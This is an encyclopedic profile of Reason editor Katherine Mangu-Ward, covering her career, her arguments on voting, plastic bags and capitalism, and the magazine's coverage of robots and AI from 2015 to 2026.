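# Katherine Mangu-Ward: Her Career, Her Editorship of Reason and Her Coverage of AI

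## From Yale to editor in chief: the record of her posts

Katherine Mangu-Ward is an American journalist and the editor in chief of Reason, a libertarian monthly that also runs a news website, a video channel and podcasts. She interned there in 2000, then worked at The Weekly Standard and The New York Times before returning in 2006. She has edited the magazine since 2016. Reason's biography of her opens with her cover stories, including a defense of plastic bags and a case against voting. She often appears on radio and television.

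Lanny Friedlander, then a student at Boston University, founded Reason in 1968. By Reason's own account, Robert Poole, the philosopher Tibor Machan and the attorney Manny Klausner took over its finances and editing within a few years. Its publisher today is the Reason Foundation, a nonprofit that also does policy research. In a 2023 podcast interview with The Fund for American Studies (TFAS), a nonprofit that places students in internships and gives fellowships to young journalists, Mangu-Ward said the foundation's researchers work mostly at the state level, on issues such as public pensions, marijuana legalization and transportation. The magazine's motto, "Free Minds and Free Markets," is a fair summary of libertarianism, the view that the state should have little power over individuals and markets. The word "libertarian" takes a capital L only when it refers to the Libertarian Party, a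 separate organization that runs candidates. In Washingtonian's *Five Questions for Katherine Mangu-Ward* (2016), Mangu-Ward said she was not a registered member of the party when she became editor, and she called Reason "a small 'l' libertarian outfit, not a party organ."

The main sources for Mangu-Ward's appointments from 2006 onward are announcements and biographies from Reason and its foundation. Most of the detail about the earlier years comes from her own memory, much of it from the TFAS interview she gave about two decades later.

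### Yale and two internships

At Yale, Mangu-Ward was editor in chief of the Yale Free Press, an alternative student paper. Its money came from the Collegiate Network, a program of the Intercollegiate Studies Institute (ISI), a conservative educational nonprofit. ISI also made her an Honors Fellow and later published a short profile of her as one of its successes. Her title at the paper comes from that profile and from TFAS's introduction to the podcast. She told Roger Ream, the president of TFAS, only that she had been "involved" with the paper and had enjoyed it.

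Mangu-Ward received a BA in philosophy and political science from Yale in 2002. The year comes from *An Interview with Katherine Mangu-Ward, Editor-in-Chief of Reason* in The Politic, a Yale student magazine. Reason's biography mentions the degree but not the date, so the year relies on one source, though a well-placed one. It is consistent with an account from the journalism institute Poynter (2016), which says she was still at Yale during her 2000 internship.

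She did at least two internships. One was with the columnist John Leo at U.S. News & World Report, which she mentioned to Ream without giving a year. The other was at Reason in the summer of 2000. She told Washingtonian that Reason's Washington bureau was then one man in a rented room on Pennsylvania Avenue, and that her desk stood in the hallway beside the fax machine. She spent a good part of the summer transcribing a long interview with Gary Johnson, then the little-known governor of New Mexico, who had some libertarian ideas. By the time she told the story, he was the Libertarian Party's presidential nominee.

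Mangu-Ward still didn't think of journalism as a job. It "just seemed like fun," she told Ream, and at graduation she was "a recovering objectivist." Objectivism, the philosophy of the novelist Ayn Rand, treats rational self-interest as the basis of morality and unregulated capitalism as the only just economic system. Rand's heroes build things, and Mangu-Ward concluded that the moral course was to "make widgets."

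Mangu-Ward seems to have left her early Objectivism behind. She described her younger self to Poynter as "an insufferable teenage Objectivist" and conceded that it was fair to sum up Rand's variant of libertarianism as selfishness made into a political ideology. She said that she, like the large majority of modern libertarians, wants freer markets and more personal freedom because she expects them to make everyone better off. She also said that Reason has strong roots in the Randian tradition, so her route to the magazine was a common one.

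### The Weekly Standard, the Times and the Novak Fellowship

After Yale, Mangu-Ward went to work at The Weekly Standard, the conservative political magazine that Bill Kristol edited. She told Ream that she "landed a job" there, while ISI says it awarded her a yearlong fellowship at the magazine after graduation. The two accounts are compatible, and most likely she started on the fellowship and stayed on. She was first a fact checker and then a reporter. Neither she nor ISI has given dates for these posts, but she must have held both between her graduation in 2002 and her Novak Fellowship in 2005, since she had left the magazine by then.

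She has called fact checking "the most thankless job in journalism" but also very good training for a writer and editor. She was, she says, the "token libertarian" as a reporter. Kristol would wander past her desk and ask whether she really thought the country should legalize heroin. She would say yep, and he would snort and move on. She also helped Fred Barnes, the magazine's executive editor, with a profile of a young congressman named Paul Ryan. She tells all this as a good story in the Poynter interview, but the substance, a libertarian learning Washington reporting from neoconservatives she disagreed with, is consistent with everything else on record.

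At The New York Times, Mangu-Ward was a researcher and assistant to John Tierney, a columnist on the op-ed page. Reason's biography says only that she "has worked at" The Weekly Standard and the Times, which a reader could easily take to mean she reported for the Times. "I think my designation there was clerk," she told Ream, and "it was not a writing role." She was recalling the job 18 years later and was unsure of her exact title, but the nature of the work is more certain. In a testimonial on TFAS's *Robert Novak Journalism Fellowships* page, she also calls herself a researcher who "labored behind the scenes" for a Times columnist. Both statements are hers, but neither makes the job sound grander than it was, which is some reason to believe them.

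A researcher's work appears under someone else's name, which is a problem for a writer in her twenties because editors hire on published pieces. Mangu-Ward applied that test when she later did the hiring herself. She told The Politic that when applicants say they love writing but can show only a two-year-old piece from a campus literary magazine, "I don't believe them." In 2005 she was at some risk of having little recent work to show herself. She liked the job and admired Tierney but was struggling, she told Ream, to keep producing work under her own byline.

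That year she won the Novak Fellowship, which addressed the problem. It gives early-career writers a grant to report a project of their own over a year, and she could hold it part-time while still working for Tierney. In her testimonial, she credits it with giving her the motivation and resources to keep going, and she told Ream it was "an important bridge."

TFAS lists her as "Novak '05," but the fellowship had a different name when she won it. According to TFAS (2013), the Phillips Foundation launched the program in 1994 at the suggestion of Robert Novak, a political journalist and one of its founding trustees, and the program took his name only after he died in 2009. TFAS acquired the program in 2013.

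Her project was about environmentalists. Its joking title referred to 25 who had tried to save the planet and ended up making everyone's life "Just a Little Bit Worse." She told Ream that the villain in a libertarian story is too often a "faceless bureaucracy," and that she wanted to find the people responsible for particular rules. Ralph Nader, the consumer advocate, kept turning up, as did others outside government. She is not sure she ever found all 25. She says the project gave her practice at reporting on subjects other than those that interested The Weekly Standard. Shortly afterward, she went to Reason.

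### Reason since 2006

She returned in 2006 as an associate editor. That title comes from the page for *'I Am Absolutely a Product of the Libertarian-Industrial Complex'*, a podcast in Reason's 50th-anniversary series; the formal announcement of her later promotion gives only the year she joined. In 2011 she became managing editor, who usually makes sure each issue is written, edited and published on time. As managing editor, she also received a Bernard L. Schwartz Fellowship from the New America Foundation, a Washington think tank, and used it to look into the rise of online learning, according to ISI's profile. Reason's biography lists her as a Future Tense Fellow at the same think tank.

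Reason named her editor in chief on June 15, 2016. Reason (2016) announced that she would take over with the October 2016 edition, so both months appear as the start of her tenure. She succeeded Matt Welch, who had edited the magazine since 2008 and became editor at large, mainly covering the presidential campaign. Poynter counted her as the ninth editor and the third woman in the post, after Marty Zupan and Virginia Postrel. Adweek's *Reason Names Katherine Mangu-Ward Editor in Chief* gives the same dates for her earlier jobs, but it drew on her statement in the announcement and so adds little independent support.

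In the announcement, David Nott, the foundation's president, praised her "humor, smarts and strong work ethic." Welch said she combined Poole's "rational, can-do optimism" with Postrel's wonder at what free markets would come up with next, and he mentioned her "futuristic vision" as a qualification for the job.

The magazine was small when she took over, with a combined print and digital circulation of 50,000 and an editorial staff of about 30, including web and video. Its website drew 2.5 million unique visitors a month. The magazine relied on donors. She told Washingtonian that magazines of this kind don't usually make money, and that she was glad to have supporters who spared her the need for clickbait. An undated Reason Foundation job notice, evidently from some years later, gives a monthly distribution of 47,000 and 4 million web visits a month. The circulation figures suggest that readership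 has held roughly steady, but it is hard to judge the website's growth because visits and unique visitors are different measures.

Her plans were mostly about print. She wanted to run long, reported features and break up the usual order of politics at the front and culture at the back. She also wanted a new look with some of the odd, homemade energy of the magazine's 1960s and 1970s issues, and worked on it with Joanna Andreasson, the new art director. Reason introduced a new set of columnists with the redesign, including the economist Deirdre McCloskey and Lenore Skenazy, the founder of Free-Range Kids. Postrel came back to write about history.

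In 2016, though, Reason had two editors in chief. Mangu-Ward told Poynter, "I'll be running the print magazine," and said she would also write for the other platforms. Nick Gillespie, who had edited the magazine before Welch, was editor in chief of the website and the video arm, Reason TV.

That arrangement ended about a year and a half later. Reason Foundation announced in *Katherine Mangu-Ward Named Editor in Chief of Reason* that Mangu-Ward, the magazine's editor since June 2016, would now oversee all of its print, digital and video journalism. Gillespie chose to become an editor at large to spend his time writing, making videos and hosting podcasts. Under Mangu-Ward, Peter Suderman became managing editor of the website and Meredith Bragg took the new position of executive editor of Reason TV, while Stephanie Slade stayed on as managing editor of the magazine. The announcement is undated.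 It can be placed only roughly, in late 2017 or early 2018, because Gillespie's time in charge of the website and video ended in 2017 and Nott tied the change to the magazine's 50th anniversary, which fell in 2018.

The headline is almost identical to the one Reason used in 2016, so a reader who sees only the later announcement could reasonably conclude that she became editor in 2017 or 2018. She had been editing the magazine since 2016, and the later appointment extended her role to the rest of Reason.

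At some point she also became a vice president of the foundation. Her Reason Foundation biography gives her title as Vice President of Journalism and Editor in Chief, and describes the same responsibility for print, digital and video. The announcement of her wider role does not mention a vice presidency, so the title probably came later, but neither her biography nor the foundation's staff list gives a date for it. In July 2026 Reason's masthead still listed her at the top, with Gillespie and Welch as the two editors at large.

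### The "libertarian-industrial complex"

Mangu-Ward said in the anniversary podcast that she is "absolutely a product of the libertarian-industrial complex," by which she means the network of donors, foundations, fellowships and magazines that trains people with her politics and then employs them. The record bears her out, since the movement's money supported her student paper, her first job after college and the fellowship that kept her writing while she worked at the Times. Her only other posts before 2006 were two internships, one of them at Reason itself, and a research job.

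"Libertarian" is a bit narrow for this network, however. ISI and The Weekly Standard were conservative institutions, and she has described herself as only "a visitor to those shores." At an awards dinner reported by TFAS (2021), Kevin Daley, a new Novak fellow, said that "basically every person of consequence in the center right media" had come through the program at some point. He was accepting a grant and may have been exaggerating, but he was describing the broader network that supported her early career.

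She had good reason to be gracious in both places where she praised the fellowship. Her testimonial is on the page where TFAS explains the fellowship to applicants, and her interview was with the president of TFAS, which had given her its Kenneth Y. Tomlinson Award for Outstanding Journalism at that same 2021 dinner. Still, her claim that a fellowship let a researcher without a byline go on reporting is modest and quite believable. Her promotions in 2011 and 2016 are different because she had been on Reason's staff for years by then, and her editors could judge her work directly.

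Mangu-Ward sits on the board of Students for Liberty, a libertarian student organization, and in 2023 she helped judge the new round of Novak applicants. She told Ream that it can be tough to find young people who have thought hard about political philosophy and can also report. Several people she has employed at Reason, including Slade and Suderman, have also held the Novak fellowship.

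## What she has written, edited and argued in public

Mangu-Ward made her name at Reason with cover stories that defend unpopular positions. When Reason introduced her anniversary podcast, it promised to explain why she "likes to defend the indefensible" and listed her articles on voting, plastic bags and robots, along with a recipe for pot brownies. In both the voting and plastic-bag articles, she takes a belief that people seldom check, reviews the studies, and draws a conclusion rather stronger than the studies support.

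### The case against voting

In Reason's *Your Vote Doesn't Count*, the cover story for November 2012, Mangu-Ward argued that almost everyone should stay home on Election Day. She started with how rarely one vote decides an election. The economists Casey Mulligan and Charles Hunter had examined 56,613 contested races for Congress and state legislatures since 1898. A single vote decided seven of the roughly 40,000 state races and only one of the congressional races, in Buffalo in 1910. For presidential elections, she cited an estimate by Andrew Gelman, Nate Silver and Aaron Edlin, based on 2008 polls, that a random vote had about a one in 60 million chance of deciding the result, or closer to one in 10 million in a couple of key states.

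She then asked what such a chance is worth. The usual method is to multiply the probability that a vote decides the election by the gain if the better candidate wins. Mangu-Ward borrowed an example from the philosopher Jason Brennan, whose book *The Ethics of Voting* she relied on heavily. Suppose the better candidate would add 0.25 percent to GDP for one year, or about $33 billion, and each voter has a 50.5 percent chance of choosing that candidate. A vote for the better candidate is then worth $4.77 × 10⁻²⁶⁵⁰, or effectively nothing. Mangu-Ward wrote that an extra hour of sleep is worth more, as is avoiding the small risk of a fatal car accident on the way to the polls.

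This number is far too low, and her own article contains the evidence against it. One chance in 60 million of a $33 billion gain is worth $550, and one in 10 million is worth $3,300. The estimates differ so much because each voter in Brennan's example is a separate toss of a coin with a known bias, and over 120 million tosses even a tiny bias makes the winner all but certain. Real forecasters don't know the bias, since polls can be off by a few points. Mangu-Ward wrote that in any plausible scenario a vote is worth "approximately bupkes," which is true only if voters count just their own share of the gain. She quoted an argument by Gelman and his co-authors that a voter may care about everyone else's share too.

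Her argument about ignorance is better. A voter has to know which candidate would do more good, and Mangu-Ward thinks people, including Reason's well-educated readers, know this much less often than they suppose. Someone who picks the better candidate 55 times out of 100 gets only a tenth of that $550, because the wrong votes cancel most of the right ones. She also borrowed Brennan's principle that people should stay out of collectively harmful activities when doing so takes little sacrifice. His example is a firing squad of 100 about to shoot an innocent child. It would be wrong to join as the 101st shooter, even though joining would make no difference to the child. On this view an uninformed person may have a duty not to vote, though Mangu-Ward left that to each voter's conscience and opposed any legal test.

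Mitch Daniels, a former governor of Indiana, objected in a 2024 podcast interview, Liberty Fund's *Katherine Mangu-Ward on Journalism and the State*, that if everyone followed her example, "Nobody gets elected." She answered that she is not a Kantian, meaning that she doesn't test a moral rule by asking what would happen if everyone obeyed it. But she thinks her position passes that test anyway, because her rule is that people must vote when their vote will affect the outcome and may otherwise skip it. She would vote in a PTA election, for example, if only two people turned up.

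The reply does deal with the collapse. As people stay home, each remaining vote counts for more, until some of them should vote again under the rule. It leaves open who those people would be. One reader complained in Reason's *Letters and Reaction* that with fewer voters, power would lie with an even smaller minority than it does now. The rule has also become stricter. In 2012 she made an exception for a vote with "a nontrivial chance" of deciding the election. In 2023 she told Ream, in the TFAS interview, that people should feel free to vote if they know "for sure" that theirs will be the deciding vote, which almost nobody can know in advance. The earlier wording is more sensible, but a swing-state voter could reasonably regard one chance in 10 million of choosing a president as nontrivial.

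She doesn't object to people voting for fun. She compares them to football fans, who can cheer as loudly as they like as long as they don't think they are on the team. She told Ream that many of her colleagues vote in that spirit and that her own view isn't a core libertarian tenet. After discussing the article on C-SPAN's *Washington Journal*, Mangu-Ward (2012) reported in *Katherine Mangu-Ward Tries to Convince CSPAN Viewers That Their Votes Don't Count* that callers "remained largely unconvinced."

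### Plastic bags

Mangu-Ward wrote *Plastic Bags Are Good for You*, Reason's October 2015 cover story, after more than 200 municipalities and a dozen countries had banned or taxed the bags. She admired their engineering. A bag weighs less than 5 grams, holds 17 pounds and costs about a penny. She argued that the case for banning plastic bags relied on bad statistics.

Her best example is the claim, often made by environmental groups, that plastic kills 100,000 marine mammals and sea turtles a year. Julian Morris and Brian Seasholes traced the figure to a Canadian study of animals caught in fishing gear off Newfoundland between 1981 and 1984, which had nothing to do with bags. On litter, she contrasted official estimates of 3.8 to 8 percent, from Dallas and the California coast, with a 2009 national survey in which plastic bags of all kinds made up 0.6 percent of visible litter. That is a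 fair point about the country as a whole, but she also reported that bags were "only" the third-largest source of litter in Washington's Anacostia River, which the city had introduced its bag tax to protect.

The figures on emissions are more mixed than her headline. According to a 2011 British government study, a shopper must use a common polypropylene tote at least 11 times, and a cotton bag 131 times, to match the footprint of a plastic bag used once. For a weekly shopper, that takes less than three months with the polypropylene tote but two and a half years with the cotton bag, which is a good argument against cotton. Mangu-Ward replied that people forget their totes on 40 percent of trips and that about 65 percent of Americans reuse plastic bags for garbage. She also said that dirty totes can make people ill, citing a norovirus outbreak on an Oregon soccer team that investigators had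 traced to a reusable bag. She admitted that, "like a good little yuppie," she takes reusable totes to the store herself. Her evidence supports the view that bag bans achieve little, but it doesn't show that plastic bags are good for anyone.

Morris and Seasholes wrote their study for the Reason Foundation, which publishes the magazine. Mangu-Ward disclosed this and said many of her points came from the study, so her article is partly a popular version of the foundation's research. Free-market economists received the article well. Econlib (2015), an economics website, called her one of Reason's best writers. She also discussed the article on KERA, the public radio station in Dallas, a city that had just repealed its own partial ban.

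California's voters approved a statewide ban in 2016, but according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Banning the Bans* (2018), at least nine other states had passed laws to stop local officials from adopting their own. In 2015, Mangu-Ward had described a failed Georgia bill of that kind and suggested that other states might copy it.

### "Burn After Reading" and the editor's job

The July 2018 issue, "Burn After Reading," is the clearest example of what she did with the whole magazine as editor. It had a removable section of guides to activities at the edge of the law, with an instruction on the front to burn the pages. *Personal Encryption 101* was among the tamer guides. Others covered building an unregistered Glock from parts ordered online, hiring an escort and making prison hooch. The science writer Ronald Bailey edited the genes of bacteria in his kitchen. Mangu-Ward contributed the piece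 on pot brownies and an interview with Lyn Ulbricht, whose son Ross was serving life in prison for running Silk Road, an online drug market.

Reason explained in the editor's note that it published the issue partly for fun, since many of the articles grew out of fruitless Googling during office happy hours, and partly because free speech protects other rights. The right to bear arms, for example, is stronger if people may explain how easy it is to make a gun, and jurors who have read about nullification know they can acquit people charged under laws they think unjust. The staff disagreed about which article went too far. One early reader balked at the gun article, another at the one on kitchen biology.

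Publishing the issue carried a small legal risk. After Reason had a first draft of the escort article, Congress passed FOSTA, a law against promoting prostitution online. In the Reason podcast *When Does Speech About Crimes Become a Crime?*, the law professor Eugene Volokh discussed how the issue differed from *The Anarchist Cookbook*, a notorious manual of bomb and drug recipes. YouTube wouldn't host the gun video, so Reason put it on PornHub. The magazine was more used to trouble with prison censors. In 2016, one in Florida had impounded an earlier issue over a line drawing of a rifle.

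The articles in the special issue share the question of who draws the legal lines and why. Much of an editor's work is also choosing subjects and people, and Mangu-Ward told Ream that she does a lot of hiring. She thinks young journalists are often told too early that they must specialize, though each should eventually become "the guy who's covering the thing." Her choice of contributors can be pointed. In 2024 she promised Daniels "a bit of a barn burner" from Jay Bhattacharya, who was reviewing the memoir of Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known adviser on Covid. Bhattacharya had co-written the Great Barrington Declaration, which opposed lockdowns.

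She also told Daniels that print subscriptions "keep climbing," even though Reason had largely stopped advertising for them years before. She gave no number, and the two published circulation figures, both close to 50,000, don't show a rise, although they may not measure quite the same thing. She called print "a smaller part of what we do now."

### Podcasts and broadcasting

Much of the growth has been in audio and video. Gillespie (2017), in *Don't Just Sit There! Listen To the Reason Podcast!*, wrote that the Reason Podcast started in October 2016, the same month as Mangu-Ward's first issue as editor. It came out three times a week, and on Mondays she, Gillespie and Welch discussed the news. Reason later split it into three shows, probably in 2019. The Monday discussion became The Reason Roundtable, with Suderman as the fourth host.

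The format has hardly changed since, and the Roundtable still had the same four hosts in August 2026. Episodes run a little over an hour. The show also goes out on YouTube, which accounted for 14 percent of its reach in late 2025, according to *The Reason Roundtable*, a Libsyn page for advertisers. Reason listed eight podcasts in August 2026, including one read by a synthetic voice.

Her biography on Reason's website lists appearances on HBO's *Real Time with Bill Maher*, Fox News and C-SPAN, and TFAS adds MSNBC. Her prizes include the 2021 Tomlinson Award. According to the biography, she regularly loses the Los Angeles Press Club's best columnist award to Kareem Abdul-Jabbar.

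### Defending capitalism

Mangu-Ward's TED talk is about what capitalism gets right and what governments get wrong. She told Ream that people who tell pollsters they dislike "capitalism" are often thinking of their jobs or the price of groceries. She would rather restore the word's reputation than replace it. She also said that even free speech depends in practice on the cheap means of communication that capitalism has produced.

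On November 12, 2019, Mangu-Ward argued for the motion "Capitalism is a blessing" at Hunter College in New York, in a debate organized by Intelligence Squared U.S. (now Open to Debate). Her partner was John Mackey, the co-founder and chief executive of Whole Foods. They debated Bhaskar Sunkara, the founding editor of the socialist magazine Jacobin, and the Marxist economist Richard Wolff. MPR News' *Intelligence Squared debate* (2019) aired the event on public radio three weeks later.

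In Open to Debate's *Is Capitalism a Blessing?* (2019), Mackey argued for capitalism from growth and falling poverty, and Mangu-Ward made the moral case. She began with what she calls the "double thank you." When a customer buys a hot dog, both customer and seller say thanks, because each is better off. She said capitalism consists of voluntary trades like this one, while socialism would have to begin by confiscating property. She added that capitalism leaves people free to say "no, thank you" and live differently.

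Wolff answered that she was defending markets, which had existed under slavery too. He saw capitalism as a way of organizing production in which a few employers give orders to everyone else, and called it unstable, unequal, undemocratic and ecologically unsustainable. Sunkara granted that capitalism had brought material gains in the past. He wanted to keep markets for most consumer goods, but with worker-owned firms, and to have health care and education outside the market. He said that if the law shortened the working week, he would lose some freedom as an employer and his employees would gain some.

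Mangu-Ward argued strongly that workers are already free to set up cooperatives under capitalism, while Sunkara's system would have no room for her kind of firm. Wolff's own example, Mondragon, supports her. This Spanish group of cooperatives, which he credited with more than 100,000 workers, grew up in competition with ordinary companies. She was weaker on power at work. She said that people can take a different job or a lower salary, but that is easier for some than for others. She later told Ream that the double thank you requires "genuine equality in the market," and Wolff and Sunkara had disputed whether employees have that equality when they deal with employers.

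The audience voted before and after the debate. Support for the motion rose from 56 to 62 percent and opposition from 21 to 28 percent. Under the rules, the side that gained more won, which gave Sunkara and Wolff the victory by one point. "Strictly speaking, they won that debate," Mangu-Ward told Ream, who pointed out that most of the audience had been on her side. A one-point difference is weak evidence of who argued better, especially since the opponents started with far more people left to persuade.

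Her biography mentions another debate on capitalism and socialism, with Jacobin. After the 2019 vote, she said she was struck that conservative intellectuals were joining Democrats in challenging capitalism. More recently she has argued with the right, including in a debate on immigration around October 2025 that Play Podcasts lists as "Reason Versus National Review." According to Reason, she and Alex Nowrasteh, a libertarian immigration researcher, debated Rich Lowry, the editor of National Review, and Steven Camarota, who favors lower immigration.

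## How AI entered the magazine: the robot issue of 2015, the AI issue of 2024 and coverage since

Mangu-Ward wrote her first cover story on automation, *The Robot Revolution Is Here* (2015), as managing editor, a year before she became editor in chief. It ran in the April issue, and Reason still counts it among her memorable covers, describing it as "a welcome to our new robot overlords."

### The robot issue

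Mangu-Ward counted almost any automated helper as a robot, including software. Her examples included Honda's humanoid ASIMO, which could take three drink orders at once but walked like a cautious toddler, as well as her own Roomba, Tesla's autopilot and a program that wrote marketing emails. She argued that readers already lived with automation and were adapting or muddling through, as people always had. Her loose definition makes this argument much easier, because it includes devices like the Roomba that people weren't worried about.

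Her main evidence was an episode from the 1960s, which she took from the economist Timothy Taylor. In 1961, after ten months of recession, Time ran a story called "The Automation Jobless," which blamed machines for lost factory jobs and warned that office jobs were next. Unemployment was back to about 5 percent by August 1964. President Lyndon Johnson set up a national commission on automation anyway, and when it reported in February 1966 the rate was 3.8 percent. So the experts of 1961 had probably mistaken a recession for a technological change. But this is one episode, and a falling unemployment rate doesn't show whether the people who lost those factory jobs found work as good.

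Mangu-Ward also reported more pessimistic views. An Oxford study of 702 occupations had put 47 percent of US employment at risk from computers, and Bill Gates expected much lower demand for many skills within 20 years. The political scientist Charles Murray was gloomier. He thought automation was unstoppable, that it was removing the low-skilled office jobs that still connected the upper and lower classes, and that this time it wasn't creating new jobs to replace them. Time had made a similar prediction in 1961 about the new industries of its day. That prediction failed, but this doesn't mean Murray was wrong.

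She contrasted him with the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who called the fear of robots a case of the "lump of labor" fallacy, the belief that the amount of work is fixed. She also cited a University of Chicago survey in which 76 percent of economists agreed that automation had not reduced employment in the past. She concluded that a lost job will give way to another, "one you probably can't imagine," just as an 18th-century farmer couldn't have imagined IT support.

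Her examples are all old jobs, so they don't support the claim about unimaginable ones, though it may well be right. The email company was hiring salespeople, and a firm that generated local news by computer employed copy editors to check it. Uber had created work for drivers, whom its chief executive openly planned to replace with self-driving cars. The claim depends on the long historical pattern, and Murray and Andreessen disagreed about whether that pattern would continue.

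Mangu-Ward gave one paragraph to existential risk, the possibility that AI could cause human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe. She mentioned an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with such risks, and found it vague. She also reported that Elon Musk had called AI a "demon" and said it was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. She did not say whether she agreed with him before turning to her laser eye surgery.

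The article is now dated, and worry about jobs has grown. *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers* (Schena, 2026) discusses a public wealth fund as one possible response to that warning. *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*, by Senator Bernie Sanders, cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 70 percent of Americans expected AI to lead to fewer jobs. Both the warning and the poll concern future job losses rather than jobs already lost.

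The articles in the 2015 issue were more varied than its cover. According to the contents list, Reason's *Departments*, Mangu-Ward also interviewed the MIT economist Andrew McAfee about whether robots would take people's jobs. The economist Veronique de Rugy argued against a federal robotics commission, and Ronald Bailey suggested that autonomous weapons might behave more morally than soldiers. Greg Beato asked what to do when robots break the law, a question few people took seriously in 2015 but which had reached the courts by 2026.

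The economist Robin Hanson reviewed Martin Ford's *Rise of the Robots*, a book that predicted mass unemployment. Hanson had informally asked experienced AI researchers how far their own fields had come in 20 years, and most said 5 to 10 percent of the way to human-level ability. He calculated that many fields would need two to four centuries to get there if that rate held, but it didn't hold. Reason's *Archives* (2024) reprinted the estimate nine years later, in an issue partly written by chatbots.

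### The AI issue

Mangu-Ward was in charge of Reason by June 2024, when she gave most of an issue to AI. Her introduction, *We Can't Imagine the Future of AI* (2024), is partly a tribute to Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist who had died that March. Vinge popularized the term "Singularity" for the moment when machines become more intelligent than people, after which, he thought, the future is nearly impossible to imagine. For years he had expected it between 2005 and 2030. In a 2007 interview with Reason he said only that "very interesting A.I. developments" were plausible before 2030 if computing power kept doubling, and Mangu-Ward wrote that this prophecy had already come true. She was right, but that forecast would have been hard to get wrong, and there were still six years left for his bolder prediction of a Singularity by 2030.

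She described the view from 2024 as "nestled in the crook of an exponential curve." In 2015 she had placed her readers in its elbow. An exponential curve has no single bend, because the past looks flat and the future steep from every point on it, so people at every stage will feel that they are at the bend. She partly acknowledged this, noting that Vinge and others like him had long believed they were there.

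In the introduction, Mangu-Ward said she wanted to catch the moment when AI's possibilities were opening up, "before regulators have had a chance to screw it up." Vinge had told Reason that governments would have a very hard time blocking the Singularity, short of blowing up the world, but might well pervert it. Mangu-Ward thought they were trying to pervert it.

She cited as evidence Greg Lukianoff of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, who had testified to Congress that February. Lukianoff feared a government monopoly on advanced AI but thought regulatory capture more likely, in which the regulator ends up serving the firms it is supposed to control. A few established companies would then dominate with the state's backing, and the state would have a say in what their systems could tell people. This is a good argument against licensing rules that only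 large companies can afford to meet, but it doesn't rule out all regulation, and Lukianoff was concerned with censorship rather than accidents.

Mangu-Ward's other argument came from the physicist Stephen Wolfram, who was also interviewed in the issue. Wolfram said that AI is by nature not fully predictable, and that a system constrained to do only what people expect can't do very much. She took this as a reason for excitement, though someone worried about AI could accept all of it and see a reason for concern. Vinge had titled a 1993 lecture on the Singularity "How To Survive in the Post-Human Era," so he evidently didn't take survival for granted. Mangu-Ward closed with his more cheerful remark that the Singularity may be "the most likely of the noncatastrophes."

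Reason's articles on AI include "AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism," which applies the economist Bruce Yandle's theory of "Baptists and bootleggers" to the industry. Yandle's standard example is a law that closes liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support it on moral grounds, and bootleggers quietly support it because it closes their legal competitors one day a week. The Baptists give politicians a respectable reason to pass the law, and the bootleggers have the money to keep it in place. The article's subtitle is about what happens when "the Baptists are also the bootleggers." In AI, the companies that warn of danger are often the ones that would profit from rules that keep newcomers out.

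Yandle's theory helps predict which rules will pass and who will shape the details. It can't show whether a rule is good, because the Baptists may be right about the harm. When one company is both Baptist and bootlegger, outsiders have trouble telling sincere alarm from self-interest, since both would lead it to ask Congress for the same law. According to Reason's summary, a companion article in the issue argued that AI "left alone" could help small firms compete with tech giants.

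Jessica Stoya, a freelancer who covers sex work and privacy, wrote about performers who make AI copies of themselves. Fans want custom material, and a performer who owns her image can sell more of that material if a copy does some of the work. Stoya distinguishes these copies from ordinary deepfakes by the performer's consent, though one performer she quoted expected to lose control over her copy eventually.

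Some articles in the issue were less hopeful. One reported that AI could take over the paperwork doctors hate, but another argued that new technology won't solve the "wicked problems" of public policy. Bailey had seen a moral case for robot weapons in 2015, but the 2024 article on war warned that "bureaucrats in cubicles" would kill more people than Terminators. The contents list describes no article as being about extinction.

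Mangu-Ward called the 2024 issue Reason's "first-ever AI issue," but on April 24, 2024, she told Juliette Sellgren, the host of a Liberty Fund podcast, that "Reason's previous AI issue" had come out eight or nine years earlier (Sellgren 2024, *Katherine Mangu-Ward on AI*). She must have meant the 2015 issue, whose cover story was about robots taking jobs. Both descriptions are reasonable, since the 2015 issue was nominally about robots but much of what she called a robot was software.

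### AI in the office

The magazine also experimented with using AI to produce the 2024 issue. It printed machine-written text in blue, the color ChatGPT had picked for artificial intelligence. Claude 3 Opus, a model from Anthropic, wrote the glossary, including the definition of "hallucination," the term for made-up information in a model's output. In her introduction, Mangu-Ward said that any clear line between human and machine work was almost certainly already obsolete.

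Her own use of ChatGPT supports her point. She told Sellgren that she mostly uses it to find out what ordinary people think about a subject. If she had come up with three objections to an article, the chatbot might supply a fourth, which she could then answer in the piece. A paragraph written that way would still appear in black.

The staff used AI programs to make nearly all the pictures. Mangu-Ward told Sellgren that they had made the images at different times, so readers could see the tools improving from one part of the issue to another. The early images had the usual faults, such as extra fingers and misspelled words. She credited the improvement to better programs and the staff's growing skill at writing prompts. She presented the whole issue as a first draft that would soon look laughably dated.

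Transcription made the most practical difference. For years Reason had paid a woman to transcribe long interviews, work Mangu-Ward had once done there as an intern. The staff kept checking whether software was good enough, and quite suddenly it was. Transcripts became nearly instant and nearly free, though Mangu-Ward doubted that software would ever get the capitalization of "libertarian" right. She thought the change was entirely good. It was also a small example of machines taking over paid human work, which she had written about in 2015. She spoke warmly of the transcriber but didn't say what work the woman found next.

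The podcast *The Best of Reason* is a better example for the optimists. Each week a copy of Mangu-Ward's voice reads a long article aloud. ElevenLabs built the copy from old podcast recordings, after she recorded a phrase to prove that the voice was hers. It sometimes stumbles over names. She said she would never have had time to read the articles herself, so nobody lost work and listeners got something new. In 2024 Reason told listeners that a machine was reading. That courtesy will matter more as the copy loses its remaining oddities of rhythm.

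By 2026, Reason routinely used AI-generated images in its daily journalism. It credited the image generator Midjourney on several articles that year, usually alongside a human illustrator.

### Coverage in 2025 and 2026

The magazine's AI coverage broadened after the special issue. In *The AI Therapist Will See You Now*, Camp (2025) looked at chatbots as therapists for people whom traditional therapy doesn't reach. But most of the later coverage is about whether AI is dangerous and who should control it.

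*Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* (Chilson, 2026) reviews *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Chilson calls this an extraordinary claim and complains that the book offers thought experiments instead of extraordinary evidence. Asking for such evidence is fair in general, but the request is hard to meet here because nobody can observe how a superhuman machine behaves before somebody has built one.

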